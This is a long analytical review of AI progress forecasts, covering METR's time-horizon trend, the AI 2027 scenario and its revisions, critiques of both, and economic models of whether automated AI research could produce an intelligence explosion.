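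METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. On that line, the horizon doubled every seven months. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues calculated that, if the results carried over to real work, AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month within five years.

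METR's unit is much easier to interpret than a score on an intelligence scale, but equal increases in it may not always mean equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses the data, which by then covered 228 tasks, and compares METR's method to item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty together. METR instead bases difficulty on how long a task takes humans. Human time is a good guide to what AI finds hard, except for a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The leading models crossed most of that range between March 2023, when GPT-4 was at about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 was at 40 minutes. Some of the apparent speed-up in those years could therefore be an artifact of the unit.

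### One series, three doubling times

METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks. It did not retest the models from before 2023, so the full series combines old estimates with new ones. The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the start date of the fit.

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in the January figures. A horizon of one working month (167 hours, or 10,020 minutes) is 31 times as long, so reaching it would take almost exactly five doublings. The table shows when a model would reach that horizon at each rate.

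| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Horizon of a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

If growth had been exponential throughout, the starting year would make little difference to the estimated doubling time. METR noticed that the new estimates made the full series slightly less linear on a logarithmic scale. There may have been a single break around 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, or the doubling time may have been shrinking all along. After a single break, it could stay at 89 days or drift back towards its earlier value. If it has been shrinking steadily, the next doubling would take less than 89 days. The series contains too few models to tell which pattern is correct.

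In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling error, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Lowering the starting value by 20% delays the date when the horizon reaches one working month by a third of a doubling, which is one month at the fast rate and two at the slow one. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% has a larger effect. When b is 1, it adds two doublings, or between six and thirteen months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, at which the horizon for 50% success reaches one working month in July 2027.

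*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, makes a similar extrapolation with more safeguards. It fits lines to data starting in 2019 and in 2023, at both success rates, and extends them to a working day, week, month and year. It resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates. It also fits the line to earlier models alone and checks its predictions against later models, which few horizon forecasts do. But the paper concedes that its ranges leave out the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks. They also leave out uncertainty about the shape of the curve, because every resample is fitted with a straight line.

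### Not enough long tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, a range of nearly four doublings. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it would reach a working month in June 2026 starting from the upper end of the interval, or in May 2027 starting from the lower end.

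METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Its next leading result, for Claude Mythos Preview, was only a lower bound of 16 hours, and METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable. Like METR, *The Customer Is the Builder* leaves such models out of the fit. This is sensible, but it can flatten the line slightly, because models near the limit are dropped only when their measurements happen to come out high.

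The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the tests had become too limited only for measuring horizons at a 50% success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he asked for results at 95% or 99%, since unreliability has been the main trouble with these systems. He is right that 80% horizons leave more room to measure, as Mythos Preview's was about 4 hours.

A model's 99% time horizon depends on the curve assumed to relate success to task length, and nobody has checked that curve at such a high success rate. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes an alternative to METR's logistic curve, in which a model runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a person. Its chance of success then halves each time the task lengthens by one 50% horizon. Both curves put the 99% horizon far below the 50% horizon. For a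 model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, Ord's curve gives a 99% horizon of 14 minutes, and the logistic with b at 1 gives just under 10.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in the rest of its title as also "getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks would take people so long that METR had to estimate their length. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing the doubling time, but one whose factor grows with task length changes the slope, and therefore the doubling time.

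### From benchmark tasks to research work

Kwa and colleagues listed several ways their tasks differ from real ones. A computer can score every task automatically, the model never has to deal with other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes too far in concluding from these differences, and from a small sample of human testers drawn largely from METR's own circle, that the graph shows almost nothing of substance. The series ranks successive models in a sensible order and has followed a fairly regular trend for years, which would be surprising if it measured nothing. But because the tasks have clear answers, the trend doesn't show how well models do on tasks that lack them.

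Automatic scoring probably matters most for AI research. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success and works best where a program can check the answer. A program can't check a choice of research direction that way. METR's November update included tasks that call for such judgement, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. On tasks with checkable answers, the exponential growth continued.

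METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tried a more direct comparison by randomly giving participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is useful evidence that a better model makes a person faster, but it comes from a pilot with only one task, and the result of that task can be measured by timing the script.

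*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares the benchmark with records from inside AI companies. It reports that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's series are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Part of the gap is expected, because METR times competent programmers who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster.

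A constant gap would only delay a forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 15 months at 89 days each or 2.7 years at 196 days each. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. But five months is a short record, and researchers choose which tasks to give the models. If they give better models harder tasks, the success rate can stay flat while the models improve.

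### The accelerating curve in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommends him because of his earlier forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", which reads like a slightly garbled but reasonable history of the following years. The forecast was an out-of-sample success, though the blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027* and was not a neutral judge.

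The scenario's first major milestone is the superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. To estimate when it would arrive, Kokotajlo's colleagues extended METR's series to the time horizon they thought such a system would need. They gave some weight to exponential growth and some to slower growth, but they also gave substantial weight to faster growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

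AI 2027 gave three reasons for expecting time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. First, their growth had already sped up in 2024. Second, each doubling of task length would probably require fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can handle a one-month project can probably handle a two-month one, while going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require abilities that the model lacks. Third, a system that matched skilled people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such a system is possible, growth has to become faster than exponential at some point.

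The last reason is sound, but it doesn't show when the bend begins or how sharp it is. The 10% figure was a judgement. Both columns in the next table start from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes and a first doubling that takes 89 days.

| Horizon | Every doubling takes 89 days | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| Working month | February 2027 | November 2026 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | December 2027 | May 2027 |
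| 100 working years | August 2029 | November 2027 |
| Unlimited | Never | May 2028 |

Assuming that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last brings the forecast date for month-long tasks forward by about three months, and it determines the date for very long tasks. The 1960 population forecast used the same growth law in another form, and the date at which the horizon becomes infinite is just as sensitive to how quickly the doubling times shrink. If each doubling took 5% less time instead of 10%, that date would be October 2030. The forecast also included a separate boost from AI systems helping with research before they could take it over. The size of that boost depends on the returns parameter r, the ratio of returns on research labour to the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

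Within weeks, Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures* correctly reported that OpenAI's newest models were on the faster curve rather than METR's seven-month line, and growth stayed faster than that line over the next year. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the seven-month line gives about 5.5 hours for March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview and found at least 16. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different sets of tasks. An exponential with a constant four-month doubling time gives 12 hours for that date, and a curve whose doubling time starts at four months and shrinks by 10% with each doubling gives 15. The data support faster growth but don't show that it is still accelerating.

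### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long attack on the forecast, "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models". Much of it concerns the accelerating curve, which titotal thought was supported by weak arguments. It also points out that a curve of this type reaches infinity soon whatever time horizon today's models have. The forecast therefore depended surprisingly little on the measurement it seemed to be based on.

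A calculation with the table's assumptions confirms this. If Opus 4.5 had managed only 19-second tasks, a thousandth of its real horizon, the exponential would reach a horizon of one working year almost two and a half years later than it does with the real figure. The accelerating curve would reach it only about eight months later, and would still become infinite in May 2028, because that date depends only on the length of the first doubling and the rate at which later doublings shorten.

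titotal also showed that quite different curves pass through METR's points and lead to very different dates. The forecast did consider several curves, which is more than von Foerster and colleagues did. But the probabilities it gave them were personal judgements, so the final distribution looked more like the result of a calculation than it was.

Eli Lifland, who led the timelines work, replied in detail. He accepted several of the technical criticisms, corrected the model and agreed that the project should have described its limits more clearly. He still thought an accelerating curve was plausible, and he doubted that anyone would forecast better by not modeling the question. titotal thought that a bad model can be worse than none, because people make decisions based on it.

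The project has since come much closer to agreeing with titotal about the horizon method, though not about the conclusion. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses". They did not know what horizon full automation of coding requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added that people disagree strongly about how much the trend accelerates, which can lead to vastly different predictions. The same month, Lifland discussed when horizons become infinite in AXRP's podcast interview *50* (2026).

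### Five forecasts in nineteen months

The project has revised its dates about once a quarter since the end of 2025, and its milestones have changed too. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is the stricter equivalent for research, where the company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo gave or endorsed these dates.

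| Published | Milestone | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027, in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | SAR | Even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 |

The scenario's date was the group's most likely single year, not its median, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, which quotes Kokotajlo as saying that their timelines were already longer than that when they published. By December 2025, he thought things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and his own estimate was around 2030. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that month, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A large part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up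 research less before coding was fully automated.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule and that the quantitative measures had progressed at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace had continued, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would have come in mid-2029. Although they were grading their own work, the result is believable because it was unflattering. Two months later AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder more than a year earlier, and the August update shortened the timelines slightly again.

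Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly thanks to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone had sped up progress by 1.7 times, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of this at less than 4%. Everyone in the group now expects the SAR in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to the blogger Zvi. The group's estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

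The December model missed badly, as Lifland and colleagues plainly say. Its error was in the assumption it had revised. The project had lowered its estimate of how much AI would help before full automation, but eleven months later METR's estimate was above even the original scenario. An outcome with a 4% chance does happen one time in 25, but anyone whose model gave such low odds to what happened should suspect the model.

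The evidence behind the surprise is also imprecise. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that share applies to the logarithm of the acceleration, AI contributed a factor of between 1.2 and 2.4. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot narrow the range.

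Lifland and colleagues extrapolate in several ways, and most of the results fall in 2027.

- A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027.
- An extrapolation of the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027.
- An exponential fitted to how much faster staff say AI makes them gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulated histories in which the speed-up reaches 1.7 times by November 2026. If they also require a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date is later.

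The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of these methods rely on the past year's events inside one company, so an error in that evidence would shift their estimates together. The full model gives its early date only after Lifland and colleagues discard most of its simulated histories, and the rest tend to have extreme settings. None of the simple extrapolations uses METR's time horizons, which were the forecast's starting point.

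The original *AI 2027* scenario had time horizons growing too fast. According to Naam, it had AI completing tasks of several months by now. One of the more optimistic estimates for the best current models, by Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is 30 to 40 hours. AI research seems to be speeding up ahead of the scenario's schedule, while the ability that was supposed to cause the speedup is behind schedule. Either one of the measurements is badly off, or research speeds up at much shorter horizons than the forecasters assumed. Either way, the horizon curve did not predict the acceleration.

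Zvi also expects very fast progress, but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He notes that because growth is exponential, small changes in how fast it accelerates can move the date by a lot. Lifland and colleagues have at least named a year, so their forecast can be checked by January 2028, provided that nobody slows development before then.

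### Slower forecasts

The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed its own forecast to *AI 2027*. It recalls predicting that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters thought (FutureSearch, 2025). The others moved gradually towards its position during 2025, but by April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland had, in FutureSearch's words, "snapped back" to shorter timelines. No company has yet replaced its engineers with such a system, so the disagreement remains open.

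Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that, but its lower end overlaps with Greenblatt's range, so his forecast was probably too low. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, a forecast that will resolve within months.

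The Forecasting Research Institute has the longest record among the groups whose forecasts point to slower AI progress. It runs large panels of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a history of unusually accurate predictions about world events. In its first tournament, in 2022, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

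Superforecasters usually do well by starting from the record of similar cases and distrusting dramatic change. On these questions the record itself showed a steep trend, and they doubted it would continue. The experts also underestimated progress, though by less. The institute has since said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert still substantially underestimates progress.

Most of the panel's longer-term forecasts cannot yet be tested. In a survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Because the median expert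 also leaves a 20% chance of no such agreement this century, the date by which the experts think AGI is more likely than not to exist is later than 2050.

The panels' errors on benchmarks are a reason to move those dates earlier, but they don't determine how much earlier. A computer or a jury can check the answers on a mathematics paper, and METR's November results suggest that AI's success on such checkable tasks is ahead of its judgement. A panel could therefore predict Olympiad medals far too late and still be roughly right about when AI will be able to do whole occupations. The institute surveyed its experts before METR reported on Anthropic, so its next survey will show how much that report changed their minds.

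## Models of automated AI research in 2026

*AI 2027* extended a curve of test results, and the acceleration it expected came mostly from a judgement about the shape of that curve. Another way to forecast is to write an equation for how research produces better AI and work out what would happen if AI did the research. This is still extrapolation, but of the relation between research effort and progress rather than of progress itself. It partly answers the Lucas critique, because the equation has a separate term for the researchers, and a forecaster can replace people with machines in that term and leave the rest unchanged. The main dispute is whether the rest would stay the same.

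### The feedback equation

The usual model comes from the economics of innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and L the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·L^λ

where c is a constant. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, c·L^λ/A^β. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1 they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that a workforce of a given size can sustain.

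While people do the research, L depends on budgets and hiring. If AI does all of it, L depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers. On a fixed stock of hardware, L is then proportional to A, and with a new constant the equation becomes

dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and the curve has a blow-up date. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, progress gradually slows.

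Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. For each doubling of software quality to take the same time as the last, it must use 2^(1/r) times as much labour. The number of AI researchers doubles with each doubling of A, so progress accelerates whenever the required multiple is less than two. The last column of the table assumes a β of 1.01.

| r | Labour needed for each doubling, compared with the last | With AI researchers, each doubling takes |
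|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 2.6 times | 21% longer than the last |
| 1 | 2 times | As long as the last |
| 1.39 | 1.65 times | 24% less time than the last |
| 2.09 | 1.4 times | 54% less time than the last |

### A tenfold speed-up in seventeen months

The best-known use of this model is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), which argues that governments should prepare for one. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper focuses on software because the software loop has the shortest delays.

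Their supplement averages earlier estimates from three subfields of AI and arrives at a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 0.76 times as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, quality has to double about 8.5 times, which they round up to nine. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, from a recent estimate of how fast software improvements reduce the computing needed to train a model. The nine doublings then take

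4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By the end, AI would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues stop the calculation there and do not mention that their equation implies a blow-up date. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the blow-up, so it has risen tenfold when nine tenths of that time has passed. A tenfold speed-up after 17 months therefore puts the blow-up about two months later. They say that infinite progress is impossible and that r must fall below 1 at some point, because computers have physical limits. They don't know how far off that point is, so the 17-month estimate depends on r staying constant while the software becomes about 500 times better.

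The 17 months also begin only once AI has fully automated the research, so they don't give a date. To estimate how soon that might be, the paper extrapolates METR's faster trend, which doubles about every three months, and finds that AI would be able to complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. Any date derived from the mechanism therefore has the same problems as the time-horizon series. According to the paper, the productivity gains from AI have not reached the level needed to set off an explosion, though those from newer systems are probably getting close.

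The calculation also starts from today's pace, which is odd given another estimate in the same supplement. OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens (the small units of text that AI models produce) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That capacity is equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the tokens per task are off by a factor of ten, compared with the few thousand people who now do this work. If labour jumped from 2,000 to 2 million overnight, a λ of 1.40 would raise the growth rate about 16,000-fold, and software quality would double in twelve minutes.

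Nobody believes that, and Chan and colleagues warn that such models may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour. Leaving out the jump is the cautious choice, but the calculation then does not describe the moment of automation, when labour would change most.

A λ of 1.40 is odd in any case. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though the paper lists duplicated effort among the obstacles. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) follows standard growth theory and takes λ to be at most 1. Whether there is an explosion depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but its speed depends on the difference between them. With that ratio, r, still at 1.39, a λ of 1 would lengthen the 17 months to 23, and a λ of 0.5 to 44.

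### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can yet observe r in a company where AI does all the research, so estimates come from past human research. Over a period of steady growth, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labour. If software quality doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every 17 months, r is about 1.4.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes this comparison for several areas of AI and computer science, using the number of human researchers as the measure of effort. It finds that software has probably improved faster than the workforce has grown, which puts r above 1. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys methods for estimating r, from simple division through regression to Bayesian inference, and tries them on cases ranging from the productivity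 of whole economies to software research.

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so only the last excludes a slowdown.

The first interval spans both outcomes because r is a ratio of two growth rates that are both hard to measure, and because the dividing line between the outcomes falls near the middle of the plausible range. Suppose software quality doubles every year. If the research workforce doubles about every 25 months, r is 2.09, and if it doubles about every 9 months, r is 0.73. Researchers who estimate workforce growth by counting who publishes papers can easily be wrong by that much. In the model, nine doublings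 would take eight months at the high end of the interval and eight years at the low end, where progress would still be slowing down.

The title of Ho and Whitfill's article is a fair summary of what they think of the evidence, including their own. Their intervals cover the statistical uncertainty but not the chance that they measured the wrong things, which is the same gap that made the margin on the 1960 population forecast too small. Chan and colleagues go through several ways in which the estimates could mislead:

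- The number of authors who publish in a subfield leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas it borrows. A broader count includes people who contribute nothing. Either error matters if the groups grow at different rates.
- Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some inventions help much more on large computers than on small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is an example. If more computing produced part of the progress, r is too high.
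- Most estimates cover only the main phase of training and leave out later improvements, such as further training on specific tasks and better tools. This makes r too low.
- The estimates track how much computing it takes to train a model, while the number of AI researchers depends on how much it takes to run one.

The 17-month figure raises a further doubt, because it combines an r from one set of data with a doubling time from another. Software that doubles in quality every 4.5 months improves more than sixfold a year. For r to be 1.39 at that pace, research labour would have had to grow almost fourfold a year. If it grew more slowly, as seems likely, either r is higher than 1.39 or something other than labour, most obviously computing power, produced part of the improvement. The second explanation would count against the forecast.

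Other estimates differ widely. In an online discussion of the same question, Forethought's Tom Davidson cut his median to about 3 to allow for the role of experiments. He then argued for a further cut because each increase in computing power had given researchers easy discoveries that were impossible before, and these would stop if the hardware stayed the same. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which presented the results of the 2024 survey, had likewise warned that a model driven by thinking alone overstates the case if experiments matter greatly.

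### From human researchers to automated ones

Even a perfect measurement of r in human research could be applied to machines only under several assumptions. The first is that better software provides proportionally more research labour. Chan and colleagues defend this assumption in two cases. If the software only becomes cheaper to run, the assumption is true almost by definition, because halving the cost lets the same budget run twice as many AI researchers. If the software becomes more capable, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, which they admit is "potentially questionable".

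The assumption matters as much as r. If doubling A multiplies effective labour by 2^g instead of 2, the condition for an explosion becomes g·r > 1. If r is 1.39, g must exceed 0.72, which means that doubling quality must have at least the same effect as having 1.65 times as many researchers. Nobody has measured g for gains in capability. g could well be above 1, since many mediocre researchers may never produce what one exceptional researcher does. Yudkowsky made the same point about chimpanzees in 2008, and a value of r derived from headcounts cannot reflect this difference.

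The assumption is safe if A measures efficiency, but Ord points out that the equation then describes an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. After nine doublings, a company would have about 500 times as many AI researchers, each exactly as clever as at the start. He regards this as something like a lower bound, because the company could also use them to make their successors cleverer.

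A second assumption is that λ and β keep their values far outside the range in which anyone has observed them. As Chan and colleagues note, economists have checked these models against growth of a few per cent a year, and an explosion would involve much faster growth. People who join a research field bring different training and ideas, whereas a million copies of one model may all try the same thing first. Adding researchers also does not help with problems that have to be solved in order. But copies share what they learn far more easily than people do. These differences would change λ in opposite directions, and we have no data on which effect is larger.

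More elaborate calculations do not remove this difficulty. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* by Davidson and Houlden runs to 40 pages and simulates thousands of combinations of parameters. A reader on LessWrong objected that crude estimates are useful only if their crudeness is clearly stressed, and that Davidson and Houlden had not stressed it nearly enough. titotal had made much the same complaint about *AI 2027*. The objection is fair to the extent that running a simulation many times adds no information about the guessed parameters. But the guesses are written down, so a critic can change one and see how the result changes.

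### Experiments and the stock of computers

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and in a software explosion the number of computers hardly changes. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

In the mild case, research effort is L^(1−p)·C^p, where L is labour, C is the computing available for experiments and p is computing's share. If C is fixed, only labour grows, and r falls to (1 − p)·r. If r starts at 1.39, a share of 28% is enough to lower it to 1. This assumes that computing and labour grew at the same rate in the past. Computing almost certainly grew faster, in which case a smaller share is enough.

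In the severe case, the two inputs are complements, and no amount of one can make up for a lack of the other. Economists describe this with the formula

effort = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a negative ρ means that the inputs are complements. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes a ρ of −0.2 and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by a factor of about 30 and no more. At a ρ of −1, the same unlimited supply would only double the pace.

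With a ceiling of 30 on effort, a burst of faster progress would end within a year and would not run away. Once effort reaches the ceiling it stops growing, while ideas continue to get harder to find. With β at about 1, software quality would rise 30-fold in roughly six months, compared with 22 months at the current pace. By then the growth rate would have fallen back to today's level, and it would keep falling. Society might still find such a burst very hard to handle.

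Researchers at Epoch AI, whom Forethought quotes, knew of no good estimate of ρ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. According to Chan and colleagues, the result depends on what counts as an experiment. If useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs, the available data suggest that a software explosion is impossible. It is unclear whether they must. Tests on small models may be a poor guide to what works on large ones, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small scales, and better methods could let them extrapolate further.

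*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* uses a different equation but runs into a similar problem. It calls one parameter probably the most important unknown, and says that nobody can yet measure it or find a comparable historical case. The AI Futures Project and the more sceptical Erdil and Besiroglu disagree most about its value, and both sides rely on intuition for now.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

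Ord accepts the feedback but doubts the blow-up date. He writes the equation as dA/dt = kA^r, so his r is the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, rather than the ratio λ/β. The threshold is 1 for both. With Chan and colleagues' values, both are also about 1.39, but only because β is so close to 1. If λ were 0.5 and β were 0.25, the ratio would be 2 and Ord's exponent would be 1.25.

In this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this follows from using a power of A and need not hold for other functions. If dA/dt = f(A), the time A takes to climb from A₀ to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A), so there is a blow-up date only if that integral is finite. With f(A) = A·log A the integral is infinite, so there is no blow-up date, and A grows as a double exponential, like Kurzweil's curve for computing prices. Kurzweil had suggested this function as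 more plausible than a power of A, because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Such functions occupy a very narrow band between exponential and hyperbolic growth, and Ord's result would matter little on its own.

The band becomes much wider when Ord allows for AI improving in steps. A company trains a model, uses it for research and then trains the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some fixed minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so a blow-up is impossible, no matter how large the improvements are. Even f(A) = A², which gives a hyperbola when improvement is continuous, gives only a double exponential when the steps take equal time.

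A blow-up requires the generation times to shrink towards zero so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. If the first trip takes 12 months and the next ones take 6, 3 and 1.5, the total never exceeds 24 months. If they take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by the trip number), the times also approach zero, but their total eventually passes any limit. Ord proves that a blow-up needs only a finite sum of generation times and unbounded growth in A. The size of each improvement hardly matters, and the improvements can even get smaller each time. An AI that improved enormously on every trip would still not blow up if its generation times followed the second pattern.

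He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could make the loop arbitrarily short. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting its own instructions and tools, but they cover only a small part of what makes a better AI and would soon run out of improvements. Training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the third doubling already takes less time than a large training run, which can last three months or more. They mention ways around this, such as repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but concede that nobody knows how much these would help.

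Ord therefore expects an explosion to have four phases. AI progress is exponential while people do the research. It becomes faster than exponential while automation shortens the loop, then exponential again, at a much higher rate, once the loop cannot get any shorter, and then it levels off. A hyperbola fitted to the second phase would fit well and give a blow-up date, but its predictions for the later phases would be wrong.

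This makes blow-up dates less credible, but it doesn't make an explosion any less serious. As Ord says, if automation made the existing trend run ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year, with no change in the shape of the curve. Chan and colleagues calculate about that speed for the end of their 17 months, so their main result could hold even if the equation behind it wrongly predicts infinite progress.

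Ord's analysis also helps with the problem of measuring intelligence. Chalmers conceded that an explosion on one scale may disappear on another, such as a logarithmic one. Ord agrees when growth is faster than exponential but stays finite, since its logarithm can grow at an ordinary rate. But if a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, its logarithm does too, on the same date. A change of scale can remove the infinity only if the new scale has a maximum. METR's time horizon is such a case, because an infinite horizon would only mean that a model completes the benchmark's type of task with perfect reliability. Even if the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* reached infinity, the AI might still lack abilities that the benchmark does not test, such as learning continually or having original ideas.

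### Feedback through chips and money

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the wider economy as well as software. It describes two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one research sector makes research in the others more productive. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

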